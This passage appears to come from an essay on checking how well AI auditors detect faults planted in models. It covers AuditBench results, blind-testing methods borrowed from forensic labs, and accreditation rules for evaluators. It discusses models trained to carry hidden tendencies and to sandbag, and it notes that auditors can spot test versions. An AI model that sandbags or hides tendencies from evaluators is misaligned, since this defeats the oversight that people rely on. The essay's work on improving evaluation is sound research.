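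The scores may exaggerate how much evaluators find, and they may not show which evaluator is better either. In AuditBench, success on the models that were easiest to investigate averaged 51.3% across tools, and the best tool reached 86.6%. On the hardest models, the average was 22.2%, no tool added more than about two percentage points to plain chat, and nine of twelve made the results worse. The two groups had the same planted tendencies and differed only in how the researchers had trained the models. An evaluator that ranked first on one group could easily rank lower on the other, and nobody knows which group real faults resemble more.

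Researchers can make planted faults more natural by planting them less directly. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes a general plan of starting with artificial faults and moving towards realistic ones, with less and less training aimed at producing the fault. One of the faults in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) is a partial example. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which users gave correct answers and the model agreed. They then tested whether it would also agree with wrong answers, which the training data never showed it doing.

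A regulator could also keep a collection of older models with accidental faults that were discovered after release, and use it to test evaluators who had not heard of those faults. If the evaluators found 90% of planted faults but only 50% of accidental ones, the regulator would know roughly how far to discount scores on planted faults. The collection would still leave out accidental faults that nobody has found, which are probably the hardest to detect.

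Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. Scurich and Albright compare proficiency tests to calibrating an instrument, where passing does not guarantee accurate measurements in the field but failing invalidates any claim to accuracy. An evaluator that cannot find a crude planted fault is unlikely to find a subtle natural one. Tests with planted faults also cannot check an estimate that the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, because nobody can build a model known to carry exactly that risk.

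### Evaluators who know they are being tested

People often work differently when they know someone is testing them. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* gives the example of a laboratory that measures a test sample several times and reports the average, although it would measure a customer's sample once. The examiners in Ulery and colleagues' study also knew they were being tested, and the researchers acknowledged that an undisclosed test would have been better. *Blind testing in firearms* points out that open tests also arrive with packaging and paperwork unlike those of real cases.

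The alternative is to disguise the test as ordinary work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center does this in six sections, including toxicology, firearms and fingerprints. The center's staff study how real evidence reaches each section and submit imitation cases the same way.

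Disguising a test is harder in AI evaluation, because there are few frontier models and evaluators know when to expect one. A developer could instead supply four versions of the model it wants tested and say that any number of them may contain planted faults. The evaluator would then have to examine all four as carefully as it would the real one. This could cost up to four times as much, although automated tests are cheap to repeat.

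The evaluator might recognise the altered versions by the side effects of the extra training. The British team dealt with this by giving harmless models odd habits as well. An outside body should also choose the faults and keep the answers from the developer's staff, who might want a lenient evaluator to pass. A leak can greatly help the people being tested, as it did when KPMG learned in advance which audits the inspectors would examine.

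### Accreditation and fees

A regulator could use planted faults to decide who may evaluate frontier models, much as medical regulators use test samples. Suppose it adopted the laboratories' rules, with 20 planted faults in each round, a pass mark of 80%, and suspension for failing two rounds out of three:

| True detection rate | Chance of passing one round | Chance of suspension after three rounds |
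|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 63% | 31% |
| 70% | 24% | 86% |
| 60% | 5% | 99% |

These rules would reliably remove an evaluator that finds 60% of planted faults and keep one that finds 90%. They would require 60 faulty models per evaluator, as well as harmless ones to measure false alarms. The regulator could not keep reusing the same models, since evaluators would learn the answers, so public collections such as AuditBench are useful for practice but not for a licensing exam.

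The rules should also prevent evaluators from passing by answering "we cannot rule out a fault" every time. In the British game, the team had to state the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, it had to give every sandbagging model at least 90% and every harmless one no more than 50%, and support its accusations with evidence that a referee could follow. The regulator should set the exam, because if evaluators paid for it and could choose among suppliers, the suppliers would face pressure to make it easy, as they do in forensic science.

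Accreditation rewards evaluators for being able to do good work, but an evaluator that passes an announced exam could still be careless with its next client. Disguised tests could make that carelessness expensive. Suppose extra care costs $1m per job and cuts the share of planted faults an evaluator misses from 50% to 10%. If each miss costs the evaluator the $5m it owns, the extra care pays for itself only when more than half of all jobs contain a planted fault. If the care costs $100,000, one job in twenty is enough. Where thorough testing is cheap, fees and penalties could therefore depend on whether the evaluator finds planted faults. Where it takes months of expert elicitation, inspecting the evaluator's files would be cheaper, and a reliable inspector would need to check only about one job in five.
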